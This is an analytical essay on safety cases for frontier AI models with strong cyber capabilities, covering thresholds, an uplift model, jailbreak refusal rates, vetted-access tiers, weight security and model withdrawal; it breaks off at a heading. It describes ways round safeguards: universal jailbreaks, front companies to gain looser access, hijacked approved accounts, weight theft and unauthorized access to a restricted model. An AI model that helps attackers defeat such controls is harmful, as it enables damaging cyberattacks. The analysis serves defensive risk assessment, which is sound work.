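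Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need a larger margin because their developers can't rely on monitoring or account checks after release. They would treat such a model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one. They point out that one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else, so the developer has to consider the strongest modification that anyone is likely to share. They leave the size of the margin to an overall judgement of the model, its likely users and how well society could withstand the harm.

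A developer should avoid counting the same danger twice. If its testers have already fine-tuned the model for hacking, the model's score includes part of what an attacker could add. The margin then has to cover only the advantages the testers could not imitate, so it can be smaller than a margin on the unmodified model's score.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for uncertainty, including weak elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that attackers get around. The code sets no figure, so two signatories could choose margins of very different sizes and both claim to comply.

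### How soon a new model uses up the margin

A margin that is wide enough for one model may be too narrow for the next. AISI's estimates of progress give some idea of how quickly this happens. They are based on a model's time horizon, which is the length of the cyber tasks it can complete on its own, measured by how long those tasks take human experts.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, the figure the UK government gave when it announced the institute's first report on AI trends. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. For the newer figure, the model had to succeed 80% of the time and could use no more than 2.5 million tokens per attempt, according to Help Net Security. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the research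 firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

Suppose a developer judges that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete eight-hour tasks, and its current model can complete two-hour tasks. The margin is a factor of four, or two doublings. At AISI's November rate, new models would use up that margin in 16 months, and at the February rate in a little over nine. If an attacker has a secret method that doubles the time horizon, one of those doublings is gone from the start. The other would last eight months at the slower rate and less than five at the faster one.

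Even the faster rate may be too slow, because AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. The time horizon is also a conservative estimate of what attackers can do, because it is measured under a token limit. AISI allows 40 times as many tokens on its cyber ranges, and a wealthy attacker could pay for even more.

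Doubling times describe how fast the best models are improving. A model already on the market doesn't become twice as capable every few months, although attackers may learn to use it better. Doubling times mainly help developers estimate how soon they will need a new safety case and whether they can finish it in time.

OpenAI's margin below its High threshold did not last long. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and said it expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". About three months later, it treated a model as having crossed it.

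### When doubt counts as a crossing

That model was GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI has no definitive evidence that the model reaches the High threshold but can't rule it out, and so applies the safeguards that High requires.

The rule needs a trigger. If tests give only lower bounds, a developer can never strictly rule out that a model is dangerous, so every release would count as crossing the threshold. OpenAI uses what it calls canary thresholds as triggers. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It then chose one test for each skill and set a pass mark.

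OpenAI considers passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. Its cyber range, for example, has no defenders who might interrupt the model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, though some of the measured differences between the two models were small. The score on the consistency test, CVE-Bench, in which models attack real flaws in web applications, rose from 87% to 90%. The two models did equally well on the professional capture-the-flag exercises.

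When a model scores below the pass marks, doubt still counts in the developer's favour. OpenAI did not give GPT-5.2-Codex the High label because the model was not consistent enough in its tests, but an attacker with better software might have made it more consistent. The distance between the pass marks and real danger is in effect OpenAI's safety margin, and the company doesn't say how large it is. Its choice of skills also depends on known incidents, so it could miss an attack that succeeds without one of those skills.

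The public can mistake a precautionary label for a finding. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits" High, while the company's blog post said OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. The safeguards are the same whether the label is a precaution or a finding, but someone reading a safety case needs to know which it is, because a precautionary label is not evidence that the model has the capability.

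On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical, the level above High. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Less than four weeks after the announcement, on 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

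A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

In ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned that its training data might have included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

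The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI gave Astra a browser's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours, Astra had a working chain of exploits, but experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to exploit an unknown flaw in the core of a well-protected operating system and gain greater privileges.

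Barnett and Thiergart's objection doesn't weaken this evidence, because a lower bound is enough to show that a capability exists. But OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the definition's first condition refers to "many" critical systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in widely used products, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target and solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. The Critical label therefore still involves some extrapolation, in the cautious direction.

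Even these results may understate what a state could do with Astra. The definition concerns what Astra can do without human help, so the experts who supervised the browser and operating-system tests could not offer it any ideas. OpenAI notes that human researchers normally guide the model toward promising parts of the software and away from dead ends. A state's hackers would do the same, and might know of flaws that Astra had not found.

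## Measuring the effort that safeguards impose on attackers

A developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to help attackers once the model can do what GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's tests. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra also completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all 11 runs that finished, although a setup error had given it more access than AISI intended. AISI commented that a real attacker would still face safeguards and monitoring. A developer that relies on these has to show how much they hinder attackers.

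In their 2025 safety case, Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by the time an attacker needs to get past them, then convert that time into expected harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises the work and presents it as one possible way to decide how effective safeguards must be at a given level of risk.

### From a red team to a cost curve

The developer sets a limit on expected harm, for example in dollars or deaths a year. Specialists in the type of harm then write a set of requests that an attacker would need the model to answer. Members of a paid red team try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).

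For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this a safeguard evasion cost curve. One person might get 20 useful answers in a week while another gets two in a month, and the developer preserves this variation when it combines and extrapolates the curves.

Some safeguards, such as account bans, are easier to measure separately. During the main test, the developer tells red-team members when it would have banned them, but lets them continue so that they don't spend much of their time replacing accounts. It then adds the time they would have needed to get a new account after each ban. A second team estimates that time by trying to get new accounts, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team can't use.

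The rules make the red team's task easier than a real attacker's. Red team members can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers in the order the project requires. They also learn the score of each answer they submit, whereas an attacker might lose weeks acting on a wrong one. Both rules shorten the measured time, so the estimate is likely to overstate the risk.

If nobody on the red team gets an answer, the curve stays at zero. The developer then knows only that evasion takes longer than the test lasted, and can only extrapolate to longer attempts.

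### The uplift model

To convert the curve into expected harm, Clymer and colleagues start with three formulas:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the uplift, the extra harm expected in a year because the protected model is available.
- R_none is the expected yearly harm with no model, and R_post is the expected yearly harm with the protected model.
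- a is the expected number of attempts in a year, and D is the expected damage from each success.
- t is the time an attacker spends on an attempt, and T is that time treated as a random variable. Its probability density, f_T(t), is the "willingness to pay" distribution, which describes how long attackers keep trying.
- p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no model, and p_post(t) is the chance with the protected model.

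The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of different lengths, weighting each length by how common it is. The developer then multiplies this average by the number of attempts and the damage.

The published formula for the baseline R_none appears to contain a misprint. It uses the success probability for a model *without safeguards*, but the list of symbols defines p_none for the case with no model, so the version above uses p_none. Because safeguards only slow attackers down, a developer that used the printed formula would never find an uplift above zero, and every protected model would pass.

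A fourth formula brings in the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with the unprotected model, r is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, and Q is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time when nothing blocks them. E(r), which comes from the cost curves, is the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests. It is a random variable because some attackers will get past them sooner than others.

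The formula moves each point on the unprotected model's success curve to a later date. Suppose a novice makes 100 requests in 10 days. If evading the safeguards adds 30 days, the novice has the same chance of success by day 40 as they would have had by day 10 with the unprotected model.

How much this reduces harm depends on how many novices are still trying on day 40. Clymer and colleagues count only efforts that last more than two weeks as attempts, so without safeguards every attempt gets past day 10. Suppose only a fifth of attempts last 40 days, and a novice using the model has no chance of success before getting 100 answers and a 10% chance after that. Suppose a novice with no model has a 1% chance. The average chance of success is then 10% with the unprotected model and 2% with the protected one. With 20 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the safeguards cut the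 uplift from $180 million to $20 million a year.

The example also shows a weakness in the fourth formula. Novices who stop before day 40 are given no chance of success, although they would have had a 1% chance without the model. If they go back to working without it and keep that chance, the average rises to 2.8% and the uplift to $36 million. A careful developer would therefore use p_none wherever it is higher than p_post.

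Reporting only the average delay can understate the risk, because the chance of success also depends on how widely evasion times vary. Suppose half of the novices get past the safeguards at once and the other half need 60 days. The average delay is still 30 days, but half of the attempts now reach the 10% chance of success on day 10, so the average chance is at least 5% instead of 2%.

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list six assumptions behind it and concede that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, one assumption is that novices can't use more than a fixed number of answers a day, and the developer can set that number high.

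### Testing the premises against a state team

The calculation covers only novices with less than $30,000. A separate claim deals with everyone else, namely that the model can't push risk above the limit except by helping novices along one particular route. The only evidence Clymer and colleagues list for this claim is an expert assessment of the model's capability tests. If the claim is wrong, a developer could estimate the uplift for novices perfectly and still badly underestimate the total.

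The estimate also depends on the red team being more competent, on average, than the novices. To keep red team members trying hard, Clymer and colleagues suggest barring them from owning shares in the developer and dismissing contractors who do much worse than the rest.

"On average" leaves a gap even for novices, because one unusually able person can share a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) with others. Clymer and colleagues partly close this gap by having the red team search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The developer can test whether the red team is faster than novices by recruiting people who fit the definition of a novice and giving them the same requests. It can't run this test for state attackers because it has nobody to compare the red team with.

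Suppose instead that the attacker is a state team at RAND's OC4 level, with 100 people, a year and $10 million. A 30-day delay would stop four fifths of the novices in the example, but it would take up only a twelfth of this team's year. The team may lose even less time, because its members can search for jailbreaks simultaneously and share what they find.

The team can also use its budget to get around one of the safeguards. In the example, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets when they are priced below what a novice might conceivably pay. This leaves the more expensive ones available to buyers with more money.

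Another safeguard is a daily update that blocks newly discovered jailbreaks. In the red-team test, the developer updates the model after every three answers, because experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three a day. A state that runs the model as an agent, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, could benefit from far more answers before the next update.

Some of the supporting evidence also fails when the attacker is a state. Clymer and colleagues dismiss data poisoning (planting material in a model's training data to make it misbehave later) because they think nobody able to do it would plausibly want to help novices make pathogens. But a state could poison the data for its own use. They also argue that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, which is much less certain if a state might steal the weights.

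The uplift model may, however, underestimate how well safeguards deter states, because it assumes that an AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. A state that uses a monitored service also risks revealing its targets and methods to a foreign company, so it might avoid the service even if evading the safeguards took only an afternoon.

This method is hard to apply to cyberattacks, whoever the attacker is. Clymer and colleagues intend it for any kind of harm, but much of their supporting evidence concerns biological weapons. They warn that it is hard to write a representative set of requests when there are many routes to harm, and they suggest testing on especially easy or innocent-looking tasks instead. They also leave open what to do about harms that follow within days, before the developer can respond, as can easily happen with a network intrusion.

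### Hidden skill can raise or lower the estimate

A developer could still apply the uplift formulas to a state attacker by replacing the novice's numbers with estimates for a stronger attacker. Suppose experts expect five attempts a year, each causing $1 billion of damage if it succeeds. They put the average chance of success at 0.30 without the model and 0.40 with it. The uplift is 5 × $1 billion × (0.40 − 0.30), or $500 million a year.

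If the attackers have secret tools that give them a 0.38 chance without the model, and the model still raises it only to 0.40, the uplift is $100 million. The developer has then overestimated the uplift by a factor of five, even though the attackers are more dangerous than the experts believed.

If attackers are better at using the model than anyone expects, the estimate of uplift is too low instead. Suppose they succeed 30% of the time without the model, as the experts thought, but 60% of the time with it. The uplift is then $1.5 billion, three times the estimate.

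A hidden skill can also leave the uplift unchanged. If the attackers' secret tools raise both chances by 0.08, to 0.38 and 0.48, the uplift is still $500 million, but total expected harm rises from $2 billion to $2.4 billion.

To get a conservative bound on the uplift, the developer has to assume that attackers are weak without the model and strong with it. Chances of 0.20 without the model and 0.60 with it would produce an uplift of $2 billion, four times the original estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this cautious risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A developer that assumes attackers are already very capable makes its own model look safer, even though the assumption sounds cautious.

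This gives developers a reason to treat secret evidence unevenly. A company's safety case would be helped by intelligence that attackers already succeed 38% of the time, but weakened by intelligence that they could reach 60% with its model. If a safety case cites confidential evidence for a high baseline success rate, a reviewer with security clearance should also ask the intelligence agency what it knows about how attackers use AI.

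The formulas use the same number of attempts with and without the model. This may be reasonable for novices, but a state short of skilled staff might use the model to run more operations. If the number of attempts rises from five to eight and the chance of success rises from 0.30 to 0.40, expected harm increases from $1.5 billion to $3.2 billion. This uplift of $1.7 billion is larger than in the case where attackers were secretly good at using the model.

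### What OpenAI reported about Astra

OpenAI used a broader threat model for Astra than the 2025 safety case did. It considered well-resourced attackers, smaller operations, and people who make repeated attempts. The scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each scenario, OpenAI asked whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

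In the result it publicised most, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests came from AI models that OpenAI had instructed to get past its earlier models' safeguards.

The comparison therefore favours Astra, and OpenAI acknowledges that its older models were bound to do badly on prompts designed to defeat them. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, so Astra's score doesn't just reflect training against the same attacker. Cyber was still the weakest of the five categories tested. In the other four, which covered biology and violence, Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of prompts.

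OpenAI gives a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4% for the cyber result. The interval accounts for chance variation in the prompts, but not for attack methods that none of the attacking models used.

Astra improved much less on cyber tests that were not built around jailbreaks. On conversations drawn from real use, its average safety score was 0.970 out of 1, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983. In simulated agent tasks based on real use, it scored 0.997, above Sol's 0.985.

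The 91.5% figure is for the model alone. In the released product, a fast classifier looks for messages about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI can also restrict suspicious accounts further or ban them. The full system should therefore stop more attacks than the model alone.

Under standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. It completed 92% under the looser restrictions that OpenAI gives approved defenders. An attacker who got around the standard restrictions would therefore gain far more help with writing exploits.

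OpenAI also put considerable effort into attacking its own safeguards. It says that any model of this kind probably has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different prohibited requests. It aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. That effort is close to the quantity that Clymer and colleagues call E(r), but OpenAI does not report it as a time or a cost curve.

It does report that one part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours on A100-class processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, more than 13 times the novice's budget but less than half of what RAND allows for a single OC3 operation. The true cost was higher because this figure excludes the computing that the attacking models used. An outsider might need to spend even more, since OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard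 policies.

The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI doesn't report how much computing each discovery took. That figure would be more useful to a safety case than the total, because it would give a first estimate of how much computing an attacker would need.

Four private red-teaming firms also tested the safeguards and could see which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to open up prohibited areas and leave the model's abilities largely intact. This is encouraging evidence about broad failures, but a skilled team that is missing only one step may need only a narrow failure. OpenAI says it also tracks narrow failures that enable an important step towards severe harm.

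OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Its public documents don't include estimates of the number of attempts, the damage or the chances of success, so an outsider can't calculate an uplift from them. OpenAI keeps a fuller report on the safeguards internal, partly because publishing it could help attackers.

### Why a refusal rate does not bound a patient attacker

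A refusal rate measures how often single attacks fail, but a patient attacker can keep trying until one works. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 90% chance in 26. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, again assuming independent attempts, five would give more than a 90% chance. Astra's higher refusal rate therefore means an attacker needs about five times as many attempts, which is a real improvement but would not greatly hinder someone who could spend a year trying.

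OpenAI's second test accounts for persistence. Its attackers hold conversations of several turns and adjust their approach as the model responds. OpenAI reports the results by attacker budget, meaning the number of attempts. With a budget of 50, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the 50 attacks. Astra did better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from those used in its training.

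This measure is much better for a safety case because it shows how protection declines as the attacker keeps trying. But it covers only the attackers that OpenAI built, and a developer can't infer much about effort from the number of attempts without also knowing how long each attempt takes and how soon the account would be banned.

Attempts are also not really independent. The same 91.5% average could describe a model that fails at random on 8.5% of attacks of every kind, or one that always resists most kinds of attack but always fails against a few that make up 8.5% of the test.

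An attacker who needs 100 answers would have to make nearly 1,200 attempts on average against the first model, giving OpenAI's monitors many chances to notice. The attacker needs to find only one method that works against the second model, and can then get the 100 answers in 100 requests unless OpenAI discovers and blocks the method first. The two models would be easy to tell apart on a cost curve, because the time needed rises steadily with each answer from the first model, while nearly all the time spent on the second comes before it gives any answers.

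A reusable jailbreak is especially valuable to a state, because the state can spread the effort of finding it over many operations. Suppose a team takes 200 days to find a jailbreak and then uses it in 20 operations before OpenAI blocks it. The safeguards add an average of 10 days to each operation. The uplift model treats every attempt as independent, so it would add the full 200 days to each operation and greatly overestimate the protection.

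## Limiting access, protecting the weights and responding after release

A developer that cannot estimate a state's skill can instead try to keep the state from using the model's dangerous abilities. If only 50 organisations have access to them, the developer needs to know about those 50 and anyone who might impersonate or infiltrate them, but not about every possible attacker.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

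Anthropic took this approach in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. It offered the model only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power and water suppliers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity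 agency also gained access.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small unauthorized group on a private Discord channel reached the model on the day of the announcement by guessing its web address. According to Fortune (2026), which was relaying a Bloomberg report, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group based its guess on leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group had not used the model for attacks, but it reportedly still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

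This did not require state-level skill. An intelligence agency could have recruited the same contractor, and would have had strong reasons to keep the recruitment secret.

Each new partner also gives a state another way to reach the model. Suppose a state has a 1% chance per year of reaching it through any one partner, independently of the others. With 50 partners, the state has about a 40% chance a year of reaching it through at least one, and with 200 partners, about 87%. The developer doesn't know the real rate, which depends on how good states are at breaking into companies.

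### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic later moved from restricting the model to restricting who can use it without the full safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is the version for wider release and has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it released Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyber capability.

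A state without approval was not supposed to be able to send Mythos Preview any requests, but it can now open an ordinary account with Fable or Astra and start looking for a jailbreak. Access checks only make it harder to obtain the version with fewer restrictions, so the developer's safety case still needs a full safeguard argument for the public version, including an estimate of how long a patient attacker would take to jailbreak it.

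Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the Daybreak programme run by OpenAI both offer looser restrictions to approved security professionals. In late 2026 they had these levels:

| Access level | Who can get it | Help with cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: standard | General users | Secure code review and patching; Astra with standard safeguards |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not from Astra |
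| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals from Astra; access to specialised cyber models |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Approved individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Approved organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on clients' or their own systems; exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Approved organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

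eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the public version of Astra refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* gives a sample refusal where the model declines to build an exploit but offers to write a tool that checks for the flaw. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that Daybreak Blue members would get access to Astra for advanced cyber work after an initial group of testers. In November, Blue members still had only the standard version.

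Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will also prevent some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

### What identity checks achieve against a state

Anthropic asks an individual applicant for a government-issued photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number as well. OpenAI verifies individuals' identities and requires them to have a physical security key. It puts organisations through a business check and then an internal review. Novices who want fewer restrictions must therefore give their real names or obtain somebody else's documents, which should deter many of them.

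A state could use a front company to apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. A small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply if it has been in business for a year and publishes information about its services. It also needs two testers with offensive security certificates, and a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, but an intelligence agency could meet them all by hiring certified testers who believe the work is genuine and using a second front company as the client. RAND's OC4 attacker, with $10 million and a year, could probably afford this. The operators in the GTG-1002 campaign only told Claude that they were defensive testers, but a front company could support that claim with documents.

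The checks can still slow such a state down by lengthening the time it needs to replace a banned account, which Clymer and colleagues count as part of the effort of evasion. A ban hardly matters if replacing the account takes an afternoon, but if it takes a new company with a year of history, a single ban could use up an OC4 operation's entire schedule. A well-organised state would prepare several companies in advance, but each one increases the risk that somebody will expose the scheme.

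US officials help Anthropic review applications for Specialized Access, which could make it even riskier for an attacker to apply through a front company. The officials may know that a particular firm works for a foreign intelligence service, and they could object to the application without telling Anthropic how they know.

A state may prefer to take over an account that already has approval. Security keys stop a thief who has only a password, and by default OpenAI also accepts programmatic requests to its GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses. But if the attacker controls an approved employee's computer, the requests come from the right device and the right network. The provider can then detect the attacker only from the content of the requests, but a legitimate tester might ask for exactly the same exploit, and the request doesn't show whether the target's owner agreed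 to the attack.

A developer can also limit what customers receive. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a scanning product that uses Mythos 5 to find flaws in a customer's code and suggest patches. Other firms may apply to build defensive products on Anthropic's models, but their customers must not be able to direct the model or see its raw output. A state that broke into such a customer's systems could not ask the model to plan an attack, but it might still submit code that its targets use and get back a list of flaws.

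### Protecting the weights

None of these checks affects an attacker who has stolen the weights and can run the model without safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart therefore say that preventing theft is critical whenever a safety case relies on testers having tools that attackers lack.

RAND's 2024 report on weight theft defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match its five levels of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A company at a given security level can probably stop attackers at the matching level. SL3 is therefore meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

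Developers have claimed much less than SL5. When Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups and ordinary insiders. It excluded states that target the company with novel methods and the most sophisticated insiders. In RAND's terms this is roughly SL3 at best, two levels below the protection needed against the strongest attackers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights. These measures make theft harder, but listing them doesn't establish which attackers they would stop.

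Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that experts believed determined states could steal the leading models' weights and might already have done so. This limits which attackers a safeguard argument can cover. A developer might show that a state would need a year to get past its classifiers, but that delay offers little protection if the state could steal the weights in six months.

Even a small chance of theft can substantially increase the uplift that remains after safeguards. In the example of novices who give up when safeguards delay them, the safeguards cut the uplift from $180 million to $20 million a year. If there is a 10% chance that a thief publishes the weights at the start of the year, the expected uplift is 0.9 × $20 million + 0.1 × $180 million, or $36 million. A state that stole the weights would be more likely to keep them than publish them. Novices would then gain nothing from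 the theft, but the developer might never learn that its safety case had failed.

### Why open weights need a longer argument

A developer that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up these protections and can't take the model back, so Goemans and colleagues want its safety case to cover a longer period.

In a safety case for an open model, the developer has to make claims about attackers' skill, budgets and methods that will hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy. A person who downloads the model in 2026 could use it for an attack in 2031, and might by then belong to a group that doesn't exist yet or work for a state that is friendly today. The developer of a closed model can limit its safety case to the next six months and then write another.

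Time can also reduce a model's uplift, which depends on what attackers could do without it. An old model adds little once better ones are freely available. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, withholding one model helps only for that long. But the first developer to publish such a model can't rely on this reasoning, because its model gives attackers something new until others follow. If several developers each justify a release by citing the others' upcoming releases, they may all publish models that none could have justified alone.

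Another argument for open weights is that models may increase society's resilience enough to offset the danger from misuse. Clymer and colleagues mention this argument but don't include it in their own safety case. In their uplift model, greater resilience would reduce the damage from each successful attack, or the chance of success, and would not depend on slowing attackers down.

For software flaws, the idea is attractive because it requires little knowledge of attackers. A properly fixed flaw is useless to everyone, including a state that had kept it secret and a group nobody has heard of. But a fix has to reach the computers at risk. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue about two months before WannaCry, which spread through machines that had not received the update. Anthropic reports that defenders' main bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching the many flaws that models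 find. That work may take months, while attackers can use an open model from the day it is released.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

If a developer keeps control of its model, it can correct some mistakes about attackers after release. Goemans and colleagues rely on this for novel attacks, which nobody can test in advance. Their template requires evidence of three arrangements:

- **Monitoring:** The developer watches the model, what people build with it, and the wider activity of attackers. It works with specialist firms and public authorities, joins groups that share information about threats, and follows new research.
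- **Revision:** A written protocol sets out how the developer will update the safety case when circumstances change, for example when attackers adopt a new method.
- **Emergency withdrawal:** Another protocol describes how the developer will promptly take the model offline if there is evidence that the safety case is failing.

Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this part of the argument but leave the remedies to whoever writes a full safety case. The first is that harm may happen before the developer can notice and respond, or may come from copies of an open model that the developer cannot monitor. The second is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market.

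In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models in response to a government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reports that Anthropic had no way to restrict access by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It announced this the same evening. The government later lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations.

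Withdrawal can be fast once somebody has decided on it, but Anthropic objected strongly to the decision. It understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that recalling models on this basis would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

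The dispute shows how the second defeater works in practice, though Anthropic may have been right about this jailbreak. The more customers rely on a model, the stronger the evidence its developer will want before withdrawing it, and evidence about secretive attackers is rarely strong. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so Anthropic had to judge the danger from what it had heard and seen elsewhere.

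A developer could make withdrawal more credible by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger it and giving the decision to people who aren't responsible for sales. It can also prepare less drastic steps than a shutdown. For example, OpenAI has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers hold drills before release to practise responding to a new danger.

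### When the safeguards suddenly fail

A universal jailbreak would test these arrangements most, and Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually. To see how much time a developer would have to respond, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards. In each run, novices begin their attempts at random times while the safeguards are working. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the model behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue faster.

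The yearly rate of expected harm, averaged over many runs, began to climb when the jailbreak appeared, crossed the developer's limit three months later and then levelled off. The hypothetical developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so even if it could not repair the safeguards, it would restrict access in time.

The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary. The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the developer's month begins only when it recognises that risk is rising, so it has two months to notice. That may be plenty for a jailbreak that people share on public forums, but a state that found one would keep it private, and the developer might not notice within two years.

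The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack, but news of an unprotected model could attract many more attackers at once. Restricting access doesn't remove what attackers have already obtained, so a novice who got a working exploit in the first week can still use it after the developer shuts the model down.

### Attacks that are over before the response begins

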